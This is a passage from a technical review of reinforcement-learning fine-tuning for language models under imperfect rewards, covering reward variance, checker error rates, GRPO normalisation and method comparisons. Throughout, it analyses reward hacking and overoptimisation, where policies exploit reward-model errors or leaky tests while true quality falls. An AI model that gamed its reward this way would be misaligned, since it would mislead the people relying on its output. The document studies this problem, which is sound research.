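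$$\text{constant}\times\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}(r_\phi(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the starting reward variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much by either measure. The bound is only a lower limit on learning time, so high reward variance does not guarantee fast learning.

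A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, not the distances between them. Razin and colleagues use this fact to prove that, for any starting policy with a separate logit for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. Training can still be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if that model scores one good answer much higher than all the others. The time needed is then at most proportional to one over that answer's starting probability.

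They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using another reward model to supply the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth proxy ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but gave them scores that were closer together. They normalised all the reward models to a common scale, so the differences in variance below reflect how far apart each one scored the policy's answers.

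| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy, whose scores were squeezed close together, raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward, but the average of accuracy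 and reward variance had a correlation of 0.94, higher than either alone. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is usually a disadvantage.

High reward variance also makes a policy learn the reward model's errors faster. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, one model had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Training on it produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but its low accuracy kept it from producing the largest gains in true reward. In the first experiment, policies trained on the learned proxies levelled off in true reward sooner than policies trained on the true reward itself, and their true reward sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL distance.

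### How quickly the last wrong answers disappear

Reward variance at the start of training predicts little about the end, when the policy already prefers high-scoring answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies this late stage for answer checkers, which mark each answer as correct (1) or wrong (0), rather than for learned reward models. It groups the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring approaches and treats the choice between them as a bandit problem.

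In the simplest version, one logit controls $p$, the probability of a wrong answer. Let $G$ be the average advantage of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. The expected update lowers the logit by $\eta\,p(1-p)\,G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Converting a change in the logit into a change in probability brings in a second factor of $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,G\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2.$$

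Progress is fastest when $p$ is near one half and stops when $p$ is 0 or 1. If the policy never answers a prompt correctly, training has no correct answers to reinforce.

With a perfect checker and plain advantages (the reward minus its average), $G=1$. For small $p$ the equation becomes $dp/dt\approx-\eta p^2$, which gives

$$p(t)\approx\frac{1}{\eta t}.$$

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, makes $G$ grow as wrong answers become rare. The equation is then $dp/dt\approx-\eta p^{3/2}$, and

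$$p(t)\approx\frac{4}{\eta^2t^2}.$$

This faster decline depends on the standard deviation falling to zero. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a fraction $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ of correct answers and wrongly accepts a fraction $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ of wrong ones. Even a policy that always answers correctly then gets a mixture of ones and zeros, with standard deviation $\sigma_0=\sqrt{\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}(1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}})}$. The normalised advantages stop growing, and the decline returns to the slower form,

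$$p(t)\approx\frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J t}, \qquad J = 1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}.$$

Solving the full equations from $p=0.5$ gives the following times, in units of $1/\eta$.

| Advantages and checker | Time to 10% wrong | Time to 1% wrong | Time to 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, perfect checker | 13 | 108 | 1,013 |
| Plain, 10% of correct answers rejected | 15 | 120 | 1,125 |
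| Normalised, perfect checker | 5.3 | 20 | 63 |
| Normalised, 10% of correct answers rejected | 6.6 | 41 | 346 |

The normalised rows are faster partly because dividing by a number below 1 makes every advantage larger, which a higher learning rate could also do. The growth along each row doesn't depend on the learning rate. With plain advantages, reaching 0.1% wrong answers takes about nine times as long in total as reaching 1%. With normalised advantages, it takes about three times as long if the checker is perfect and about eight times as long if the checker rejects some correct answers.

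Learning also slows when a policy can choose among several approaches. If wrong answers are spread over many approaches, each wrong approach is rare, so training pushes its probability down only weakly. Correct approaches instead compete with each other. Rad and colleagues prove that when several correct approaches have the same reward, the one that starts with the highest probability eventually takes over, because training reinforces it most often.

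### The threshold for random checking errors

$J$ is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, also known as Youden's index. The average reward is $1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ for a correct answer and $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ for a wrong one, so the two averages differ by $J$. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, notes that the group baseline removes the false-positive rate and leaves a signal scaled by $J$. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has the same $J$, 0.3, as one that accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones. With plain advantages, the policy learns at 30% of the normal speed with either checker.

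When $J$ is positive, correct answers earn more on average and $p$ falls towards zero. When $J$ is zero, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts with sampling noise. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues conclude that when $J$ is positive, errors in checking answers change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

They estimate that a checker with $J=0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. For plain advantages, this follows from the equation. For normalised advantages, the estimate can be far too low, because false negatives also change the shape of the decline. By this rule, a checker with $J=0.9$ should need 11% more time. In the table above, it needs 24% more time to reach 10% wrong, roughly twice as long to reach 1%, and more than five times as long to reach 0.1%.

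The claim about the end point also holds only for training without a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the policy converges to a mixture of correct and wrong answers. The final odds of a wrong answer are $e^{-J/\beta}$ times the starting odds, by the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. With $\beta=0.1$ and even starting odds, a perfect checker ($J=1$) leaves 0.005% of answers wrong, but one with $J=0.3$ leaves 4.7% wrong however long training continues.

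To test the threshold, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They ran each program against tests, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

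| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results agree well with a threshold at zero. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is surprisingly large compared with the modest gains at $J=0.3$. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer programs, which get a reward of zero when they exceed the length limit. That would lower the effective $J$ further.

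The policies' scores were still far apart when the experiment stopped, so it does not show whether they would eventually reach the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and make no firm claim about final accuracy.

The paper also says that the difference between the two runs at $J=0.3$ supports its theory of late decline rates. The difference seems to count against the theory, which predicts a faster decline when the checker rejects no correct answers, because that run did worse. The late rates probably don't apply to a model that still fails most problems. At the starting accuracy, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19 when the checker rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.44 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. The same equation then predicts that the first run learns about 2.3 times as fast as the second, which fits the result.

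### Errors that repeat

The conclusion about speed and end point depends on the strong assumption that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, with the checker's error drawn afresh on each attempt (the "fresh noise" described earlier). A fixed error breaks this assumption because one particular wrong answer passes every time.

Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that always passes 20% of the time, and other wrong answers, which always fail, 70% of the time. The checker accepts all correct answers and two-ninths of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.78, well above the threshold. The correct answer and the passing wrong answer receive the same reward, but the wrong one starts out more likely. By the result on equally rewarded answers, the policy eventually gives that wrong answer almost every time. As the failing answers disappear, almost all remaining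 wrong answers pass, and $J$ falls to zero. A positive $J$ at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy ends up giving correct answers when errors repeat.

Real test suites make this kind of error. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python tasks. The rewards came from either the original three or so tests per task or about a hundred extra ones. After 400 steps, the main model's accuracy on new tasks was 0.2 percentage points lower with the original tests. The bandit model predicts that the share of wrong programs earning a reward will shrink, but it did not in two of the three model families. The runs may have been too short for either a decline or a takeover. Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives, unlike random ones, caused anything from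 a plateau to a collapse.

Almost all the errors of a learned reward model repeat, so the "rate, not fate" result can't be carried over to it.

### A policy that stalls at the best answer

A small example shows the effect of the slowdown when the reward model's highest-scoring answer is not the best one. The policy chooses among three answers, each with its own logit, and trains with plain advantages and exact gradients.

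| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 |

The reward model correctly ranks A last but wrongly ranks C above B. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its average proxy reward is 0.34 and its average true reward is 0.32. B's logit rises at $0.3\times(0.8-0.34)=0.138$, while C's rises at only $0.1\times(1-0.34)=0.066$. Although C has the larger advantage, the policy samples B three times as often, so training on the flawed reward initially moves the policy mainly towards B, the best answer.

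A policy that has dropped A and gives B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.1 has a true reward of 0.92 and an average proxy reward of 0.82. C's logit therefore rises at a rate of only $0.1\times(1-0.82)=0.018$. Reward variance is 0.0036, compared with 0.176 for the first policy, and training has almost stalled at a very good policy.

The policy has not stopped moving, though. B now scores slightly below the average, so its logit falls at 0.018 while C's rises. With only B and C left, the probability $c$ of C follows

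$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 0.4\,\big[c(1-c)\big]^2.$$

This is the earlier equation with the proxy gap of 0.2 in place of $G$, doubled because two logits now move instead of one. Starting from 10%, C's probability takes 33 units of time to reach 50% and about 300 to reach 99%. If it starts from 1%, it takes 270 units to reach 50%. The policy converges to always choosing C, which has a true reward of 0.2.

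In a numerical solution, training that starts from the first policy never quite reaches a true reward of 0.92, because C gains some probability while A is still losing its share.

| Time | Probability of B | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 18 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
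| 42 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

True reward peaks at about 0.80 and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Between times 10 and 30, the true reward stays above 0.7. By time 100, C has about 95% of the probability.

Shang and colleagues prove that such stalls can last arbitrarily long when the highest-scoring answer starts out much less likely than the second-best one. The time the policy takes to leave the second-best answer grows at least as fast as the top answer's starting probability raised to the power $-14/13$, so making the top answer ten times rarer raises this lower bound about 12-fold. The stall's length also depends on features the answers share. If raising the second-best answer's probability also raises the top answer's, the policy may hardly stall at all, but if it lowers the top answer's, the policy may never reach the top answer.

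They found a similar stall when they used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. One instruction might be to start the answer with a verb. When each instruction earned half the reward and one was much easier at the start, the model could learn the easy one and neglect the other. Rewarding only answers that followed both could lead it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, either reward usually worked. Even when one was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned both quickly from partial rewards.

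In the three-answer example, the stall leaves time to stop training while true reward is still high, if someone can tell when it is high. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation would shorten that time. But the stall depends only on the proxy rewards and the policy's probabilities. If the true rewards of B and C were swapped, the policy with 90% on B would have a true reward of 0.28 and would take just as long to move to C, the better answer.

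## What dividing rewards by their spread does to noise

The stall at a good answer happens because similar scores produce small updates. The original version of GRPO largely removes it by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j-\bar r)^2.$$

In a group of two answers, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 therefore move the policy as far as scores of 1 and 0. In a larger group of $N$ answers, the squared advantages add up to $N$ unless every answer has the same score.

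### Why the division is more than variance reduction

For a single prompt, dividing by $s$ multiplies the average update and its noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the noise. Researchers still often describe this division as variance reduction. *BNPO* (Xiao, Zhang and Cao, 2025), for example, presents it as a way to lower gradient variance when rewards vary widely.

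Dividing by the spread changes how much each prompt counts. Without the division, the logits move 100 times as fast on a prompt whose two answers score 0 and 1 as on one whose answers score 0.50 and 0.51. With it, they move equally fast on both. If two such prompts pull a shared parameter in opposite directions, the pulls cancel with the division, while without it the parameter moves almost as far as the prompt with the wider gap would move it alone.

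The expected update therefore no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, it follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, because that function's derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 increases this function about four times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also identifies the division, not the baseline, as the step that changes the objective.

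Dividing rewards by their spread can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. Training on this reward settles on a mixture of two answers. With groups of four, the division moved the calculated settling point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the division ended at 0.695. This case is unusual because ordinary reward models score each answer separately.

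Dividing by the standard deviation can still lower the gradient variance of a whole batch, because it changes how much weight each prompt gets. Xiao and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct answer varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. They find the scaling with the least variance in a family that includes both plain and GRPO advantages. By their formula, GRPO's division minimizes the variance only when $a=b=1.5$. When the policy answers nearly every prompt either always correctly or always wrongly, the best scaling is close to no division.

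### The three-answer example with scaled advantages

In the earlier example, the reward model gives answers A, B and C scores of 0, 0.8 and 1, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.2. At the first policy, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.42. At the second, with 90% on B and 10% on C, it is 0.06. Dividing the plain logit speeds by these numbers gives

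$$\text{B at the first policy: } \frac{0.138}{0.42}\approx 0.33, \qquad \text{C at the second policy: } \frac{0.018}{0.06}=0.30.$$

The harmful shift towards C is about an eighth as fast as the useful shift towards B with plain advantages, and about nine-tenths as fast with scaled advantages.

Once only B and C remain, the probability $c$ of C follows

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=2\,\big[c(1-c)\big]^{3/2}.$$

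The score gap between the two answers has cancelled out, so the policy now moves towards C just as fast when the reward model scores C slightly higher as when it scores C much higher. The table shows how long C takes to go from 10% to 50%.

| C's lead in proxy reward | Plain advantages | Scaled advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33 | 2.7 |
| 0.02 | 330 | 2.7 |
| 0.002 | 3,300 | 2.7 |

With one prompt and exact gradients, dividing rewards by their spread changes only how fast the policy moves along its path. Training from the first policy therefore passes through the same mixtures as it would without the division and reaches the same peak in true reward.

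| Proxy reward | True reward | Time, plain advantages | Time, scaled advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.76 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 0.79 | 0.80 | 18 | 5.6 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 | 30 | 7.9 |
| 0.88 | 0.56 | 42 | 10.1 |

Dividing rewards by their spread shortens the climb to the peak from 18 units to 5.6, but it shortens the fall from the peak to 0.56 by a larger factor, from 24 units to 4.5. A lower learning rate would lengthen both phases by the same factor, so it could not make the fall longer than the climb again.

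Real groups are finite, which brings back part of the slowdown. When C has a probability of 10%, 43% of groups of eight contain no C. Every answer in such a group has the same score, so the group produces no update. C's average speed is then about 0.21 instead of 0.30, which is still 13 times its speed with plain advantages and the same groups.

### Amplified noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give a simple account of when this hurts. They write each reward as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the answer's true usefulness and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The division then uses

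$$s^2\approx\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2.$$

Dividing rewards by their spread makes every prompt contribute the same total variance to the update, even when most of that variance is noise. The paper concludes that this scaling helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on each of two prompts. True usefulness has a standard deviation of 0.4 across answers to the first prompt, while all answers to the second are equally good. With plain advantages, noise makes up about 3% of the two prompts' combined squared advantages. With scaled advantages it makes up 51%, because the second prompt now counts as much as the first and its advantages are all noise.

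Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a related result for language models that act over several turns, for instance to solve puzzles or search the web. For $k$ independently sampled answers to a prompt, the mean squared error of the scaled gradient estimate is at least

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big\|^2.$$

Without the division, the floor is $\tau^2/k$ times the same expectation. Dividing every advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards divides the squared error by the reward variance, so the floor rises as that variance falls.

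The proof assumes that the noise averages zero for each answer and has the same variance for every answer to the prompt. It also uses the exact mean and standard deviation of the rewards, which training can only estimate from a small group of answers.

The floor grows as one over reward variance, but only up to a limit. $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the observed rewards, which includes the noise, so the ratio $\tau^2/\mathrm{Var}(r)$ can never exceed 1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio is 0.015 when true usefulness has a standard deviation of 0.4, 0.5 when that falls to 0.05, and 1 when all answers are equally good. As the spread in true usefulness shrinks, the floor rises steeply at first and then levels off where the update is entirely noise.

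Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered the extreme case in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, where they trained a model to rewrite both search queries and documents so that each query would find the right documents. The reward for one rewrite depends on the rewrites it is paired with, so they averaged over random pairings, which left a sampling variance of about 0.00001. When all the rewrites in a group were equally good, GRPO's division raised this variance to 1, so the policy received random advantages and training failed.

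### Amplified fixed errors

Even when amplified, fresh noise changes direction from one scoring to the next. Wang and colleagues show that when independent updates average zero, the expected squared distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of updates. After 10,000 such updates of equal size, the parameters have typically moved about as far as 100 updates in a single direction would take them. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduce this wandering. But raising the noise variance from 0.00001 to 1 makes the policy wander about 300 times as far in the same number of updates, and it can lose useful behaviour as it does.

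If a fixed error always pushes the parameters in the same direction, 10,000 updates move them 10,000 steps, and bigger groups do not shorten that distance. RAGEN-2's bound does not cover this case because it assumes that the noise for each answer averages zero.

The noise that Li, Zhang and colleagues describe in a learned reward model's scores must be mostly fixed error. Their formula still describes how much of the spread within one group is error, but not whether the errors on different prompts cancel or reinforce each other. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good but the reward model slightly prefers the longer ones, dividing by the spread turns that preference into a full-sized push towards longer answers.

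Small samples of human responses can cause the same problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers rewards estimated from a limited number of people's responses. When these rewards differ by no more than the sampling error, chance in who responded determines the signs of the scaled advantages, but dividing by the spread makes the advantages as large as they would be for real differences. If training uses the same responses throughout, the error stays fixed.

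### Tests with learned rewards and with exact ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments, each comparing two versions of GRPO that differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt and scores from a learned reward model. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, where a program checked the final answers.

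| Reward and measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward: AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Learned reward: Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Learned reward: different answers on a novelty test | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Checked maths: correct on one attempt | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Checked maths: correct in at least one of 128 attempts | 53.4% | 53.4% |

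The pattern fits their account, but the experiment did not measure the noise. It also had no true reward for the chat prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it may share some of the reward model's preferences. The two chat policies may also have moved different distances from the starting model, because removing the division changes the size of the advantages relative to the KL penalty. The ablation did not compare the policies at equal KL distance, so the gain could come partly from less optimisation.

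With an added reward for answers that differed in meaning, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval score from 51.6% to 55.2% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 69.7% to 68.8%, a drop well within that benchmark's margin of error.

On maths problems with checked answers, Xiao and colleagues found equally little difference. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 47.1% across four benchmarks both with a group-mean baseline alone and with GRPO.

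Wang and colleagues did not test their error floor directly. In their closest experiment, they sorted prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by reward variance and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one quarter of the prompts at a time. The success rate was 21.1% and 19.5% for the two highest-variance quarters, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. The model learned less from prompts with little reward variance, but that could happen even without dividing rewards by their spread, because such prompts also contain less signal.

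A second experiment made the moves in a navigation game increasingly random. As randomness rose, success fell and dropping low-variance prompts helped less. It stopped helping when 80% or more of the moves were random. At that point, high reward variance mostly reflected luck. Neither experiment compared scaled and plain advantages at a known level of reward noise.

### Training without the division

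The best-known alternative is Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which keeps the group-mean baseline but does not divide by the rewards' standard deviation, $s$. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, the Dr. GRPO paper showed that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1. For rewards of 0 and 1, the update without the division equals $s^2$ times the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong answers, while GRPO's equals $s$ times that difference. When the policy is right 99% of the time, these factors are 0.0099 and 0.0995, so learning slows far more under Dr. GRPO as accuracy nears 100%.

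Wang and colleagues ran both methods, along with a filter that dropped prompts with little reward variance. The table shows the highest success rate during training.

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| FrozenLake (navigation) | 70.9% | 23.2% |
| Maths questions | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 95.7% | 96.5% |

These results don't support the idea that plain advantages are generally safer. Dr. GRPO did much worse than GRPO on FrozenLake, where only reaching the goal earns a reward. This may be because rare successes are informative there and GRPO's division gives them more weight. On average, the filter improved GRPO by 3.7 points and Dr. GRPO by 0.8. This would make sense if the division amplified noise on low-variance prompts, although the filter made GRPO worse on FrozenLake. The game or an answer checker supplied the reward, and task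 success was also the measure of quality, so the comparison provides little evidence about a flawed reward model.

Liu and colleagues also dropped the division in their retrieval system. With keyword search, training raised a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.363 to 0.403. Three alternatives, including GRPO's group scaling and batch-wide scaling, reached 0.364 to 0.376. One of them also left out the division but did not rebalance the advantages of queries and documents, so removing the division was not enough to produce the gain. The reward was the same ranking measure, calculated from known relevant documents, so this test also used no learned reward model.

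### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

Batch-wide scaling divides by the same standard deviation for every prompt in a batch, so a prompt with little reward variance keeps its small share of the update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* proves that this share is proportional to the prompt's share of the reward variance. If the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the batch's is 0.4, the typical advantage for that prompt is 0.025, instead of the 1 it would be if divided by the prompt's own standard deviation.

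Liu and colleagues found that REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch, gave mostly positive advantages to answers for an easy query and mostly negative ones to answers for a hard query. Subtracting each group's mean before dividing by the batch's standard deviation avoids this problem. With Adam, the result should be close to using the advantages without the division, because Adam cancels most changes in overall scale.

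Another option is to add a constant $\epsilon$ to the group's standard deviation before dividing. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a group with a standard deviation of 0.4 keeps 79% of its total squared advantage, while one with a standard deviation of 0.003 keeps only 0.3%. This would remove most of the amplified noise in Liu and colleagues' system and leave large differences mostly intact, but it would also slow learning from small but real differences.

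### The case for scaling

Small score differences are sometimes real. If B and C had each other's true rewards in the three-answer example, the division would take the policy from a poor answer to the best one in a fraction of the time. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division works like an optimiser that adapts its step size. Where a prompt's rewards vary little, the slope of the objective also changes slowly, so a larger step is safe. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division. The gain depends on the average standard deviation of rewards within prompts. In their experiments on maths problems, however, the results of different normalisation schemes were no longer statistically distinguishable at 7 billion parameters.

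With a learned reward model, faster convergence also means learning its errors faster.

Scaling helps less on very hard prompts than the formula suggests. Suppose a policy answers correctly 1% of the time. With the exact mean and standard deviation, a correct answer would have a scaled advantage of 9.9. In a group of eight with one correct answer, its advantage is only 2.6. Groups without a correct answer produce no update, so the mean in any group that does produce one is at least 0.125, instead of the true 0.01. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

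The same limit offers some protection against extreme errors. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) notes that no scaled advantage can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of eight, however large the reward error. Suppose four correct answers score 1, three wrong answers score 0, and an error gives a fourth wrong answer a score of 10.

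| Answer | Plain advantage | Scaled advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer scored 10 | 8.25 | 2.62 |
| Each correct answer | −0.75 | −0.24 |
| Each other wrong answer | −1.75 | −0.56 |

The division prevents this one group from dominating the batch, but it also shrinks the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers from 2 before the error to 0.32 after it. With or without the division, the error makes all four correct answers less likely.

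### Increasing reward variance on purpose

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and spreads the rewards out before computing the advantages. It builds on Razin and colleagues' finding that training is slow when the starting policy has little reward variance. Its method, GRPOVI, replaces the rewards in each group with new values that have the largest possible variance. The new values must stay within fixed limits, keep the same average (weighted by the starting policy's probabilities) and never reverse the order of two answers.

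The solution gives the best answers the highest allowed reward, the worst answers the lowest, and any others a single value in between. Suppose four equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the limits are 0 and 1. Their new rewards are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. The variance rises from 0.035 to 0.18, but the first answer's lead of 0.3 over the second disappears, while the second's lead over the third grows from 0.1 to 0.6. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1, the second and third answers may be in the wrong order, yet their new rewards differ as if one were much better.

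The theory behind GRPOVI doesn't fully explain why it should work, because the method passes its new rewards to standard GRPO, which divides them by their standard deviation. This cancels the increase in overall spread. In the example, the advantages change from 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07 to 0.94, 0.94, −0.47 and −1.41. The average of their squares is 1 in both cases, so GRPOVI changes only how GRPO divides the update among the answers.

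Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with GRPOVI on two proxy reward models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters. They scored the policies with ArmoRM, a separate and more accurate reward model that stood in for true reward. Over four runs per setting, GRPOVI reached clearly higher ArmoRM scores than GRPO after the same number of steps, on both training and test prompts. They made only one pass through the prompts at a low learning rate and did not compare the methods at equal KL distance. The gain is good evidence of faster early learning, but it doesn't show whether true reward would later peak lower or begin to fall sooner than with GRPO. They leave the effect of noisy rewards to future work.

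## Policy-gradient methods compared on noisy rewards

Researchers usually compare policy-gradient methods by how much reward they earn, or how many problems they solve, after a fixed amount of training. Whether such a comparison provides evidence about overoptimisation depends on where the reward came from, what kind of errors it contained and whether anyone measured true quality separately.

### Simple baselines against PPO

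Ahmadian and colleagues made the best-known comparison in 2024. When they tested PPO's critic, the proxy reward fell as they accepted more bias to reduce variance, so they then tried methods with no critic. They trained Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on conversations with an assistant (HH, for "helpful and harmless"). For each model and task, all the methods used the same learned reward model. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to test prompts with reference answers.

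RAFT draws several answers and trains the policy to imitate only the highest-scoring one. In the table, "plain policy gradient" means PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no limit on each update.

| Method (answers per prompt) | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, HH, Pythia | Win rate, HH, Llama | Tokens per answer, HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (4) | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RAFT (4) | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
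| RLOO (2) | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RAFT (2) | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |

RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, but the reason is unclear. RLOO used two or four answers per prompt, and it treats a whole answer as one action, whereas PPO treats each token as a separate action. In the last two columns, ranking the methods by win rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by answer length. A judge that prefers longer answers could produce much of this ranking, although DPO, with 104 tokens per answer, had a win rate of only 61.9%.

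Ahmadian and colleagues say that they did not study overoptimisation, and for each method they reported the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on test prompts. If a policy's true quality peaked at step 500 while its proxy reward rose until step 1,000, they would report the checkpoint from step 1,000. Its win rate wouldn't show how good the policy was at its best or how far it had since declined. The table therefore can't show whether RLOO peaks higher than PPO or declines faster afterwards. It does suggest that RLOO, despite its higher proxy reward, had not yet lost its lead over PPO.

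The win rates followed the order of the proxy rewards in every case except the Pythia model on HH, where two answers per prompt beat four. Overoptimisation could cause this, but so could chance, because a gap of 3.9 points is less than two standard errors with 1,000 test prompts.

### Random noise added to a learned reward

Ahmadian and colleagues also added normal noise to the reward model's scores, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5, and tracked the noise-free scores. RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO at standard deviations of 3 and 5.

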